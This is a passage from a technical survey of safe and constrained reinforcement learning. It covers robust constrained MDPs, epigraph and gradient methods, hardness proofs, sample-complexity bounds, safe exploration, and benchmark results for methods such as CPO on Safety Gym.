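An exception is the *R-contamination* set, in which the next state follows the estimated model with probability $1-R$ and an adversary otherwise chooses it freely. Choosing the best action state by state works for this set, but with a shorter effective horizon, because the estimated model applies only until the adversary first intervenes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.05$, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. The set is crude because it allows a jump from any state to the worst possible one, however implausible.

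### Conflicting gradients

With linear programming and Bellman equations ruled out, most researchers turned to gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the action probabilities slightly in the direction that most improves the objective. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed that these methods can get stuck when applied to the Lagrangian, even with only two plausible models. In their example, switching actions lowers the objective's cost in one model and raises the constrained cost in the other. The two gradients cancel, so the method stops at a policy far from the best.

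The loss can be at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 1.69, where each total cost is at most 10. For some budgets, a loss this large occurs even at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so a better search for the multiplier would not help.

### The epigraph method

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the two gradients at all. Their method turns the objective into one more constraint, with a target that the designer tightens as far as possible. For a problem with a reward and one budget it works as follows:

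1. Choose a target $y$ halfway between a reward known to be achievable and one known to be too high.
2. Define the violation of a policy as the larger of two numbers: the shortfall of its worst-case reward below $y$, and the excess of its worst-case cost over the budget.
3. Look for the policy with the smallest violation. At each step, find which of the two numbers is larger and follow the gradient of that one alone.
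4. If the smallest violation is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget, so raise the target. Otherwise lower it.
5. Repeat until the range of possible targets is narrow enough, and return the policy for the highest target reached.

The name comes from the epigraph of a function, the region on or above its graph. For the two routes, starting from a range of 6 to 10, the first five rounds are:

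| Target reward | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 6.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route A with the smallest violation | 0.494 | 0.249 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| Smallest violation | 0.0244 | 0.0024 | −0.0086 | −0.0031 | −0.0003 |
| Next move | Lower | Lower | Raise | Raise | Raise |

The targets converge to 6.89 and the share of route A converges to 2/9. The method uses no Lagrange multiplier, so the duality gap does not matter.

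The paper assumes that a subroutine can compute the worst-case value of any policy, and its gradient, to sufficient accuracy. It considers only stationary policies and assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. It does not assume rectangularity, though in practice the subroutine usually needs it. Under these assumptions, the paper claimed that its algorithm finds a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$, using a number of worst-case evaluations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

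That bound is wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum withdrawing it. The proof claimed that the gradient method stops only where the violation is smallest, but step 3 wrongly treated the smallest value over a set of gradients as equal to the smallest value over all mixtures of them. The gradients from two worst-case models can be equal in size and opposite in direction, in which case their average is zero although neither gradient is.

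The reformulation and the bisection are still sound. If another method can solve step 3 to within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ and evaluate policies to within $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, $K$ rounds give a policy within $2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+2^{-K}/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum.

The experimental results also still hold. In randomly generated problems with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with low cost, both for a list of five models and for a Kullback–Leibler set. The Lagrangian method used for comparison found no feasible policy for the Kullback–Leibler set. Random problems may seldom contain the traps that the theory now describes.

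### Two rooms and a faulty button

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, constructed such a trap with three states and two models. In effect, one of two rooms has a faulty button, and the designer does not know which. Pressing the faulty button causes one unit of harm and moves the agent to the other room, while pressing the sound button does nothing. The agent can instead follow a sign, which leads it harmlessly to the room with the faulty button and keeps it there.

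The agent starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the middle of an accident with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, always following the sign has an expected harm of 0.1, all from runs that start with the accident. Always pressing has an expected harm of 0.505.

If an agent always presses the button, any small change to its policy raises the worst-case harm, although a complete switch would cut it by 80 per cent. If the agent begins to follow the sign occasionally in one room, there is a model in which that room is the sound one and the sign takes the agent to the faulty room, where it presses the button. Gradient descent that starts from the policy of always pressing therefore stays close to it forever if its steps are small enough.

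### Finding a policy is harder than checking one

A better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in general. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a list of models, even without a budget. At a discount factor of 0.99, where the total cost is at most 100, the problem is NP-hard even if the policy may miss the optimum by 48 units.

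Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which a variant of Gan and Mandal's construction illustrates. Each variable again has a state where the agent's action sets it to true or false, but each clause now has its own model. In that model, the agent visits the states for the clause's three variables, and harm occurs only if its actions satisfy none of the clause's three conditions. A stationary policy is therefore harmless in every model exactly when its actions satisfy every clause.

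Rectangularity makes robust planning tractable when there is no budget, but not when there are several. Deciding whether any stationary policy satisfies all the budgets is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The adversary chooses transitions separately in each state, but it also chooses one budget to attack for the whole run. This has the same effect as choosing one model from a list for the whole run. With a single budget, the designer can test feasibility by solving a robust MDP for the lowest worst-case cost.

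In both hardness results, computing the worst-case cost of a given policy still takes only polynomial time. A designer who uses an unreliable search method may therefore lose reward or miss a feasible policy, but can avoid deploying an unsafe policy by checking its worst-case cost first.

The 2026 paper also gives two conditions under which gradient descent succeeds if every state can be a starting state. One is that each policy has a single worst-case transition function. The other is that one of the worst-case models for a policy is worst for every state and action at once.

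| Problem | What makes gradient descent succeed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CMDP, by the epigraph method | There is only one transition function |
| Robust MDP without budgets, (s,a)-rectangular set | One model is worst for every state and action |
| Robust MDP without budgets, any convex set | A large enough penalty on the adversary for leaving the estimate makes the worst model unique |
| Robust MDP without budgets, s-rectangular set | Open; Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it succeeds |

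The guarantee is theoretical. The bound on the number of iterations contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

### Faster algorithms and their conditions

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the bisection from the epigraph method. Its method divides the objective's cost by a large constant and minimises the larger of the scaled cost and the worst budget violation. Any serious violation exceeds the scaled cost, so the method corrects violations first and then improves the objective. On four test problems it took 49 to 177 seconds, compared with 191 to 620 seconds for the epigraph method.

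The paper claims that its method finds a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. This requires the optimal policy to stay below every budget by a known margin, a much stronger assumption than the Slater condition. On the two routes, the optimal policy uses the whole limit of 0.05, so the margin is zero. Without the margin, the claimed number of iterations becomes proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and the policy may exceed the budgets by up to $\varepsilon$. Both claims predate the hardness proof, which Ghosh also co-wrote. The method still minimises a maximum of worst-case costs, so a polynomial bound cannot hold for every (s,a)-rectangular set unless P = NP.

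*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* similarly alternates between goals. When a policy violates a constraint, the algorithm improves the policy on that constraint. When the reward falls below the best recorded so far, it improves the reward. When neither happens, it stores the policy and raises the record. The paper proves convergence in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations, but only up to an error in both reward and constraints that is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest difference between two of its models at any step. An earlier version of the paper omitted this error term. In the 3-SAT construction the models differ completely, so the error is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything, and it does not contradict the hardness result.

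*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains the policy and an adversarial transition function together on the Lagrangian. It reports an error proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations when exact values are available, and says that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are needed otherwise. Fast convergence on the Lagrangian does not guarantee a solution to the constrained problem, because the duality gap may be positive.

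A designer who can accept a lower reward can more simply solve an ordinary CMDP for the estimated model with a reduced budget. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the adversary can move a probability of at most $\eta$ at each step. Then, by the same reasoning as for a true model just outside the uncertainty set, no model in the set raises a policy's expected cost by more than $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Subtracting this amount from the budget keeps the policy's expected cost within the original limit under every model in the set. Linear programming solves the resulting problem in polynomial time, whether or not the set is rectangular. For $\eta=0.001$, the reduction is only 0.09 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 it is 9.9, almost all of a budget of 10.

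## Learning a safe policy when the model is unknown

The designer of an agent that learns by trial and error can require the final policy to keep to the budget, and can separately require the agent to keep to it in every episode of training. A robot that trains in a simulator only has to meet the first requirement, since its mistakes there hurt nobody, but a robot that learns on public roads has to meet both.

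### A safe policy at the end of training

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data it takes to learn a near-optimal policy for a constrained MDP (CMDP). They assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated CMDP with a primal-dual method that averages the policies from all rounds.

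Suppose the final policy has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward and may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples is then proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

An ordinary MDP without a budget needs just as many. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the number rises to

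$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\varphi^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the Slater margin, the amount by which the safest policy stays below the budget. At a discount factor of 0.99 the margin can be at most 100. The second expression is 100 times the first for a margin of 10, and 10,000 times the first for a margin of 1.

A variant of the two-route example shows the effect of the margin. Suppose route A earns 10 and causes harm with probability 0.05, exactly the limit, while route B earns 6 and its probability of harm is lower by $\varphi$. Always taking A is allowed and optimal. However, a designer who knows each probability only to within $\Delta$ must plan with a limit of $0.05-\Delta$ to guarantee safety. If the designer has also overestimated both risks by $\Delta$, the agent takes route B on a fraction $2\Delta/\varphi$ of its trips, which lowers its average reward by $8\Delta/\varphi$.

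To keep that loss below 0.2, the designer needs $\Delta\le\varphi/40$. This bound is 0.001 for a margin of 0.04 and 0.0001 for a margin of 0.004. Since the data required grow with the inverse square of the error, the smaller margin requires 100 times as many trips. If the designer can accept a risk of 0.06, knowing each probability to within 0.005 is enough, whatever the margin.

In general, the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much reward is lost by tightening the budget, can be as large as about $1/(\varphi(1-\gamma))$. The algorithm can therefore tighten the budget by only about $\varepsilon\varphi(1-\gamma)$ without losing more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, and it has to estimate costs at least that accurately. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid needing the extra samples in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained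 Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same factor of $1/\varphi^2$ for long-run averages, and *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis to several budgets.

A real agent usually can't jump to any state it wants to learn about. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that it can learn from ordinary episodes instead. With episodes of $H$ steps, the agent needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small constraint violations are acceptable, and about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\varphi^2)$ if they are not. Both rates match known lower bounds.

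The number of episodes is large even for small problems. With 20 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the first expression is 80 million episodes and the second, for a margin of 10, is 8 billion, before constants and logarithms. These are worst cases, and many problems are easier. The guarantee also covers only the policy that the agent returns at the end, which is a mixture of all the policies it tried, some of which may have been well over the budget.

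### Learning to limit a probability

Chance constraints are much harder to plan with than limits on expected cost, but they do not necessarily take more data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study policies whose total discounted cost must stay within a budget $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The obvious approach is to test each candidate policy separately, but the number of deterministic policies is exponential, and runs under one policy say little about another. Their method computes a *certificate*, an upper bound on a policy's probability of exceeding the budget, from one set of samples that serves for every policy:

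1. For every state and action, draw $n$ next states from a simulator, and keep all the distributions that are close enough to the observed frequencies.
2. Add the remaining budget to the state. Round the starting budget down and every cost up, and stop once discounting has made the remaining costs negligible.
3. Work backwards from the end to find the highest probability of exceeding the budget that any of the plausible distributions allows.
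4. Among the policies for which this probability is at most $\delta$, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.

The third step is a robust Bellman equation whose value is the probability of a violation, so the bound holds for all policies at once if the plausible sets contain the true probabilities. Lu and Yi measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies to the candidate distribution. This reverses the direction used for robust MDPs above, so a candidate distribution can assign positive probability to an accident missing from the data.

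To leave room for estimation error, the final algorithm applies a limit slightly below $\delta$. With high probability, the policy it returns satisfies the original constraint and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin of $\rho$ in probability. The number of samples is proportional to

$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

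again apart from logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning about reward, and the second is the cost of being sure about safety. At a discount factor of 0.99 they are equal for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=0.005$. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound. They warn that the safety term is not directly comparable with the one for exact feasibility in a CMDP, because the two margins measure different things.

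The result depends on strong assumptions. Each action may lead to only a small, known number of next states, and the guarantee covers only deterministic policies. It also assumes that some solver can find the best certified policy, and the hardness results for cumulative chance constraints concern this step. Lu and Yi therefore show that a manageable amount of data is enough, but not how to carry out the computation.

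The test problem was a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of too much line overload had to stay below 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it chose the best policy every time. A baseline limited expected overload to $\delta d$, which is enough to meet the probability limit by Markov's inequality, but it returned no policy even with 10,000 samples, the largest size tested. With a perfect model, the baseline's return was only 0.2 per cent lower, so the algorithm's main advantage on this problem was that it needed much less data.

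A simpler safety constraint limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) requires about $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state and action for this case, where $B$ bounds the expected time before the agent settles into states it keeps revisiting. The learned policy may violate the constraint by up to $\varepsilon$.

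A requirement to return to a state infinitely often takes more samples to learn. If a robot circling a yard comes across its charger with probability 0.001 on each lap, it is certain to return to the charger infinitely often over an endless run. If the probability were zero, it would never return. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of 1,000 samples, however large an error the designer accepts. Wagner and colleagues prove that a term of this kind, $1/p$, where $p$ is a smallest relevant probability, is unavoidable.

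### Counting violations during training

Researchers measure the performance of an agent during training by its *regret*, the total reward it gives up compared with an optimal policy, and by its cumulative violation. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, these are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

An algorithm learns successfully in this sense if both sums are *sublinear*, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode tend to zero.

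Regret and cumulative violation are both sums over episodes, so good and bad episodes can cancel. In the original two-route example, the primal-dual method settled into a cycle of nine rounds, choosing route A in four and route B in five. Each round with A exceeds the risk limit of 0.05 by 0.05, and each round with B stays 0.04 below it, so the violations add up to zero over the cycle. The rewards also cancel, because A earns 2.22 more than the optimal mixture and B earns 1.78 less. After 900 trips the agent has no regret and no cumulative violation, although it took twice the permitted risk on 400 of them.

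Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. They define *strong* regret and *strong* violation by replacing every negative term in the sums with zero. In the example, the strong violation after 900 trips is $400\times0.05=20$, and it keeps growing at the same rate.

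How strong this objection is depends on the purpose of the limit. The expected number of accidents over the 900 trips is 45, exactly what the limit allows, so an insurer who pays for all of them has no reason to complain, but a passenger on one of the 400 trips does.

Algorithms based on linear programming already had sublinear strong regret because each policy they use nearly satisfies the constraints. Primal-dual methods lacked this guarantee because their policies oscillate. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a first guarantee for a method that adjusts only the multipliers, but Müller and colleagues consider that method too slow to compute.

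Müller and colleagues' own algorithm adds two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards entropy in the policy and one that discourages large multipliers, so that the latest policy converges instead of oscillating. Choosing the size of these terms according to the number of episodes keeps the solution close to that of the original problem. The agent explores by overestimating the value of actions it has rarely tried. Müller and colleagues proved that both strong regret and strong violation are sublinear for any number of constraints, in finite problems where some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack. This was the first such proof for an efficient primal-dual method. In their small experiments, the versions without the extra terms kept accumulating violations.

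Sublinear violation still allows a lot of harm. If the strong violation grew like the square root of the number of episodes, for instance, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average violation per episode would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total would keep growing without limit. Much of it would come early, when the agent knows least.

### Why zero violation needs a head start

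An agent that has no prior knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee that it will stay within the budget in its first episode, because any policy it picks would exceed the budget under some model consistent with the agent's information. Every algorithm that guarantees zero violation therefore starts from prior knowledge, usually a policy that the designer already knows to be safe.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives an algorithm of this kind, called OptPess-LP. It starts with a policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the budget $d$, and works as follows:

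1. Follow $\pi^0$ and record what happens.
2. After each episode, estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. Add an allowance for error to both the rewards and the costs, larger for actions with fewer observations.
3. Keep following $\pi^0$ until its own cost, with the allowance, is below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $d$.
4. From then on, consider only policies whose cost is within the budget even with the allowance. Among them, use linear programming to find the one with the highest reward, again with the allowance, and follow it for the next episode.

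Optimism about reward leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions, while pessimism about cost limits how often it can do so. Suppose the designer knows that route B causes harm with probability 0.01 but knows nothing about route A, so the agent has to assume that A always causes harm. If the probability of harm per trip must not exceed 0.05, the agent can still take A with probability $x$ as long as $x+0.01(1-x)\le0.05$, or on about 4 per cent of trips. Once the agent has learned from its observations that A's risk is at most 0.20, it can raise that share to 21 per cent, and when the upper bound falls to 0.10, the share reaches the optimal 4/9.

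The slack in the safe policy is what pays for exploration. If route B's risk were 0.046 instead of 0.01, the agent could try A on only 0.4 per cent of trips at first, and would learn about a tenth as fast. *DOPE* (2021) combines a safe starting policy with optimism about the transition probabilities as well as the objective. Liu and colleagues give its regret as

$$\frac{\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}}{d-c^0},$$

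apart from logarithms, so halving the slack doubles the bound.

"Zero violation" here means that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode is within the budget. Harm can still occur; for example, if route A were deadly, the agent would learn this by taking it.

### Recent methods for safe exploration

Some applications cannot tolerate even one unsafe step. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on Mars that must avoid every unsafe location while it learns which locations are safe. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, starts from a set of locations known to be safe and assumes a limit on how fast safety can change with distance. For example, if measurements show that a location has a safety score of at least 8, the threshold is 5 and the score changes by at most 0.5 per metre, then every location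 within 6 metres is also safe.

The rover enters a new location only if it can get there and back through locations already certified as safe. It first visits places at the edge of the safe region where its estimate is least certain, then switches to collecting reward once the remaining uncertainty is small enough. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, it never enters an unsafe location. On real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe locations as an older method, in a fraction of the time and without entering an unsafe one.

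This is much stronger than a limit on expected cost, but it also requires stronger assumptions. The rover has to know exactly where each move will take it, which rules out slipping. It also has to know the maximum rate at which the score can change with distance. If the true rate were 1 per metre, a location 6 metres away could have a score as low as 2.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent approaches for robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. ActSafe, from 2025, first explores under pessimistic constraints and then commits to a policy, which sacrifices reward early on. A 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues adds an exploration bonus to the reward and achieves sublinear regret, but Vignola and colleagues say that methods of this type are sensitive to how the bonus is tuned.

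Their own method draws several possible dynamics from a statistical model of the robot and requires each policy to satisfy the cost limit under all of them. Instead of a bonus, it sets a minimum amount of information the agent must gather in each episode, so the agent deviates from the most rewarding policy only when that policy would yield too little information. They prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost and the agent finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The designer must supply an initial model with a known bound on its error, and some policy must be safe by a margin under every model within that bound.

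The proof also requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. The number given by Vignola and colleagues' formula grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With six variables, an error bound of 2 in their units and 95 per cent confidence, it is at least 488,000. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, including on a physical robot, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

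### Why rare harm takes so much data

All the estimates so far become less reliable as the harm becomes rarer. CVaR at risk level $\alpha$ depends only on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, so most of the data contribute nothing to it. Suppose the cost of a run lies between 0 and $M$. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula averages the excess over a threshold, divided by $\alpha$. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs have any excess, so the variance of this quantity is at most $M^2/\alpha$. If the threshold is known, estimating CVaR with a standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes up to

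$$\frac{M^2}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, and a harm of size $M$ with probability $\alpha$ comes close to this number. For harms of up to 20 and a standard error of 1, the expression gives 8,000 runs at $\alpha=0.05$ and 4 million at $\alpha=0.0001$. An agent that has to tell the CVaRs of two policies apart faces the same factor of $1/\alpha$.

Entropic risk is harder to estimate because it gives weight to exponentially rare harms. A harm of size $k$ with probability $e^{-\beta k}$ contributes 1 to the average of $e^{\beta C}$, about as much as all the harmless runs together, but an agent sees it only about once in $e^{\beta k}$ runs. For a harm of size 20, that is once in 22,000 runs at $\beta=0.5$ and once in 485 million at $\beta=1$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, total harm can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is why the 2025 lower bound for entropic risk grows exponentially in $\beta/(1-\gamma)$.

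### Certifying a small probability

A designer can try to avoid these difficulties by fixing the final policy and testing it. Suppose it completes $n$ independent runs without an accident. If its true probability of an accident is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent at

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is therefore a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability. Certifying a probability of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single accident raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs in total.

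A policy must also be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. A policy with an accident probability of 0.00005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without an accident. To pass with probability 0.95, it needs an accident probability below 0.0000017, about a sixtieth of the limit. If the designer tests 20 policies and keeps one that passes, the union bound doubles the requirement to about 60,000 runs for each. Any further training changes the policy, so the runs must be repeated.

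Methods that must do more than count accident-free runs need more data. Lu and Yi also propose an algorithm that learns without a model and then tests the result on fresh runs. The test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events, and for a permitted probability of 0.0001 the theorem requires about 3 billion test runs. Their model-based certificate can reuse old data for new policies, but its bounds are wider. With 80 state-action pairs and two possible next states for each, 1,500 accident-free samples give an upper bound of nearly 1 per cent on the accident probability per step, compared with 0.2 per cent from counting alone.

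A designer who treats the system as a black box cannot get a bound below $3/n$. A designer with a model can, by splitting a rare accident into more common events. Suppose a crash requires the sensor and then the brakes to fail, and the designer can test the brakes with the sensor switched off. About 370 tests of each part without a failure bound both probabilities by 0.01 at a joint confidence of 95 per cent. The probability of a crash is then at most 0.0001, a bound that takes 740 tests instead of 30,000. This reduction depends on the Markov property. If the cold weather that disables the sensor also weakens the brakes, and the state does not record the temperature, brake tests on warm days give a bound that is too low.

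## Results in neural policies and language models

A neural policy is a network that takes in the agent's observation and outputs a probability for each action. It uses thousands or billions of parameters instead of a table with a row for each state, so a designer can train it on camera images or text, where the states cannot be listed. However, the designer can no longer use the linear program or compute a policy's cost exactly, and Paternain and colleagues showed that strong duality holds only approximately. The designer can still bound how much a small change in the policy changes its expected cost, and can test the finished policy on fresh runs.

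### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training algorithm (CPO) on a bound of this kind. It uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ before going back to the current policy $\pi_k$. Averaging this advantage over the states that a new policy visits gives the exact change in expected cost. The agent only has data on the states that $\pi_k$ visits, so CPO averages over those and keeps the new policy close to the old one. Each round solves

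$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where states come from $\pi_k$, actions come from $\pi$, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues proved that the resulting policy satisfies

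$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

The bound holds for any class of policies, including neural networks, but it is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=1$, it allows a policy to exceed its cost budget by 1,400, although the discounted total can't be more than 100 when each step costs at most 1. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require $\delta\approx5\times10^{-9}$, and training would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it, but they rejected it because its steps would be too small.

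The working algorithm solves even the problem above only approximately. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations, estimates them from samples and checks the constraint against the same estimates. If the policy still exceeds the cost limit, the next update may have to ignore reward and only lower the cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

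"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while a primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update often exceeded the limit. In one task, the primal-dual method's cost jumped when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier rose too slowly. Fixed penalties did worse on that task. With a penalty of 1 the robot ignored the safe zone, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

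### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger comparison reversed the ranking. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested CPO on the 18 simulated, constrained tasks of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty. Each step of unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, which was limited to an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The layout changed at random in each episode, so the agents could not memorise a safe path.

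The simple alternatives combined a Lagrange multiplier with one of two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as fractions of the result for unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds 25.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
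|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The multiplier methods came close to the limit, but CPO missed it by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They left out the learned safety margin of the 2017 version of CPO, tuned every method by hand and used only three training runs per task, so the comparison is not a clean test of the original algorithm.

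The multiplier methods gave up most of their reward to meet the constraints. On the Doggo tasks they earned 0 and 5 per cent of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned, so they were safe mainly because they achieved almost nothing.

Even a point or car robot that kept to the average cost limit of 25 per episode throughout training could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods without a model or a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

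### Limiting the excess instead of the mean

When the average cost is 25, the cost of a single episode can be very different, and recent experiments measure how much this matters. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) limits the expected excess of the cost $C$ over a budget $b$, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-b,0)]$, the quantity inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the state includes the cost so far. A second network predicts the distribution of future reward and cost, and a multiplier enforces the limit up to a small tolerance. The budget varies at random during training, so the designer can choose it afterwards without retraining.

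The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a later suite with the same limit of 25. The results below are for a car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards, over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Quantity limited | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, without the running total in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
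| Mean cost, with varying budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, with varying budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, with a fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All four policies satisfy the usual constraint on mean cost, but limiting the mean left about a third of episodes over budget. With varying budgets, limiting the excess over budget instead cut that share by about three quarters and lowered the reward by only 2 per cent. The worst 9.4 per cent of episodes then had an average cost of 31.4, compared with at least 46.0 under the limit on the mean. The fixed budget was the safest, but it earned 18 per cent less reward than the first policy.

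Across 22 tasks, the method with varying budgets matched or beat every baseline on reward while keeping the mean cost at or below 25. These results are empirical, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis of the method. They also mention methods that limit a quantile of the cost or a weighted average of CVaRs, and a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues that models rare, extreme costs separately.

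*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO and takes its name from an inequality that bounds a tail by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost:

$$\Pr(C\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

By this inequality, keeping $\mu+4.36\,\sigma$ within the budget limits the probability of exceeding the budget to 5 per cent. Any limit of this form has the same defect as a variance limit. With a budget of 12, for example, this limit rejects a policy that has a cost of 10 on half of its runs and zero on the rest, but accepts one that has a cost of 10 on every run.

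Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, drop the cost budget because a car has to keep its distance at every moment, not just on average. They split the agent's action into a regular part and an emergency part. The emergency part maximises the long-run rate at which the agent survives in the safe set, whatever the regular part does. Even a high survival rate can leave a high risk over many steps, since an agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. Their convergence proof is for a problem with finitely many states and actions, so it does not carry over to neural policies in general.

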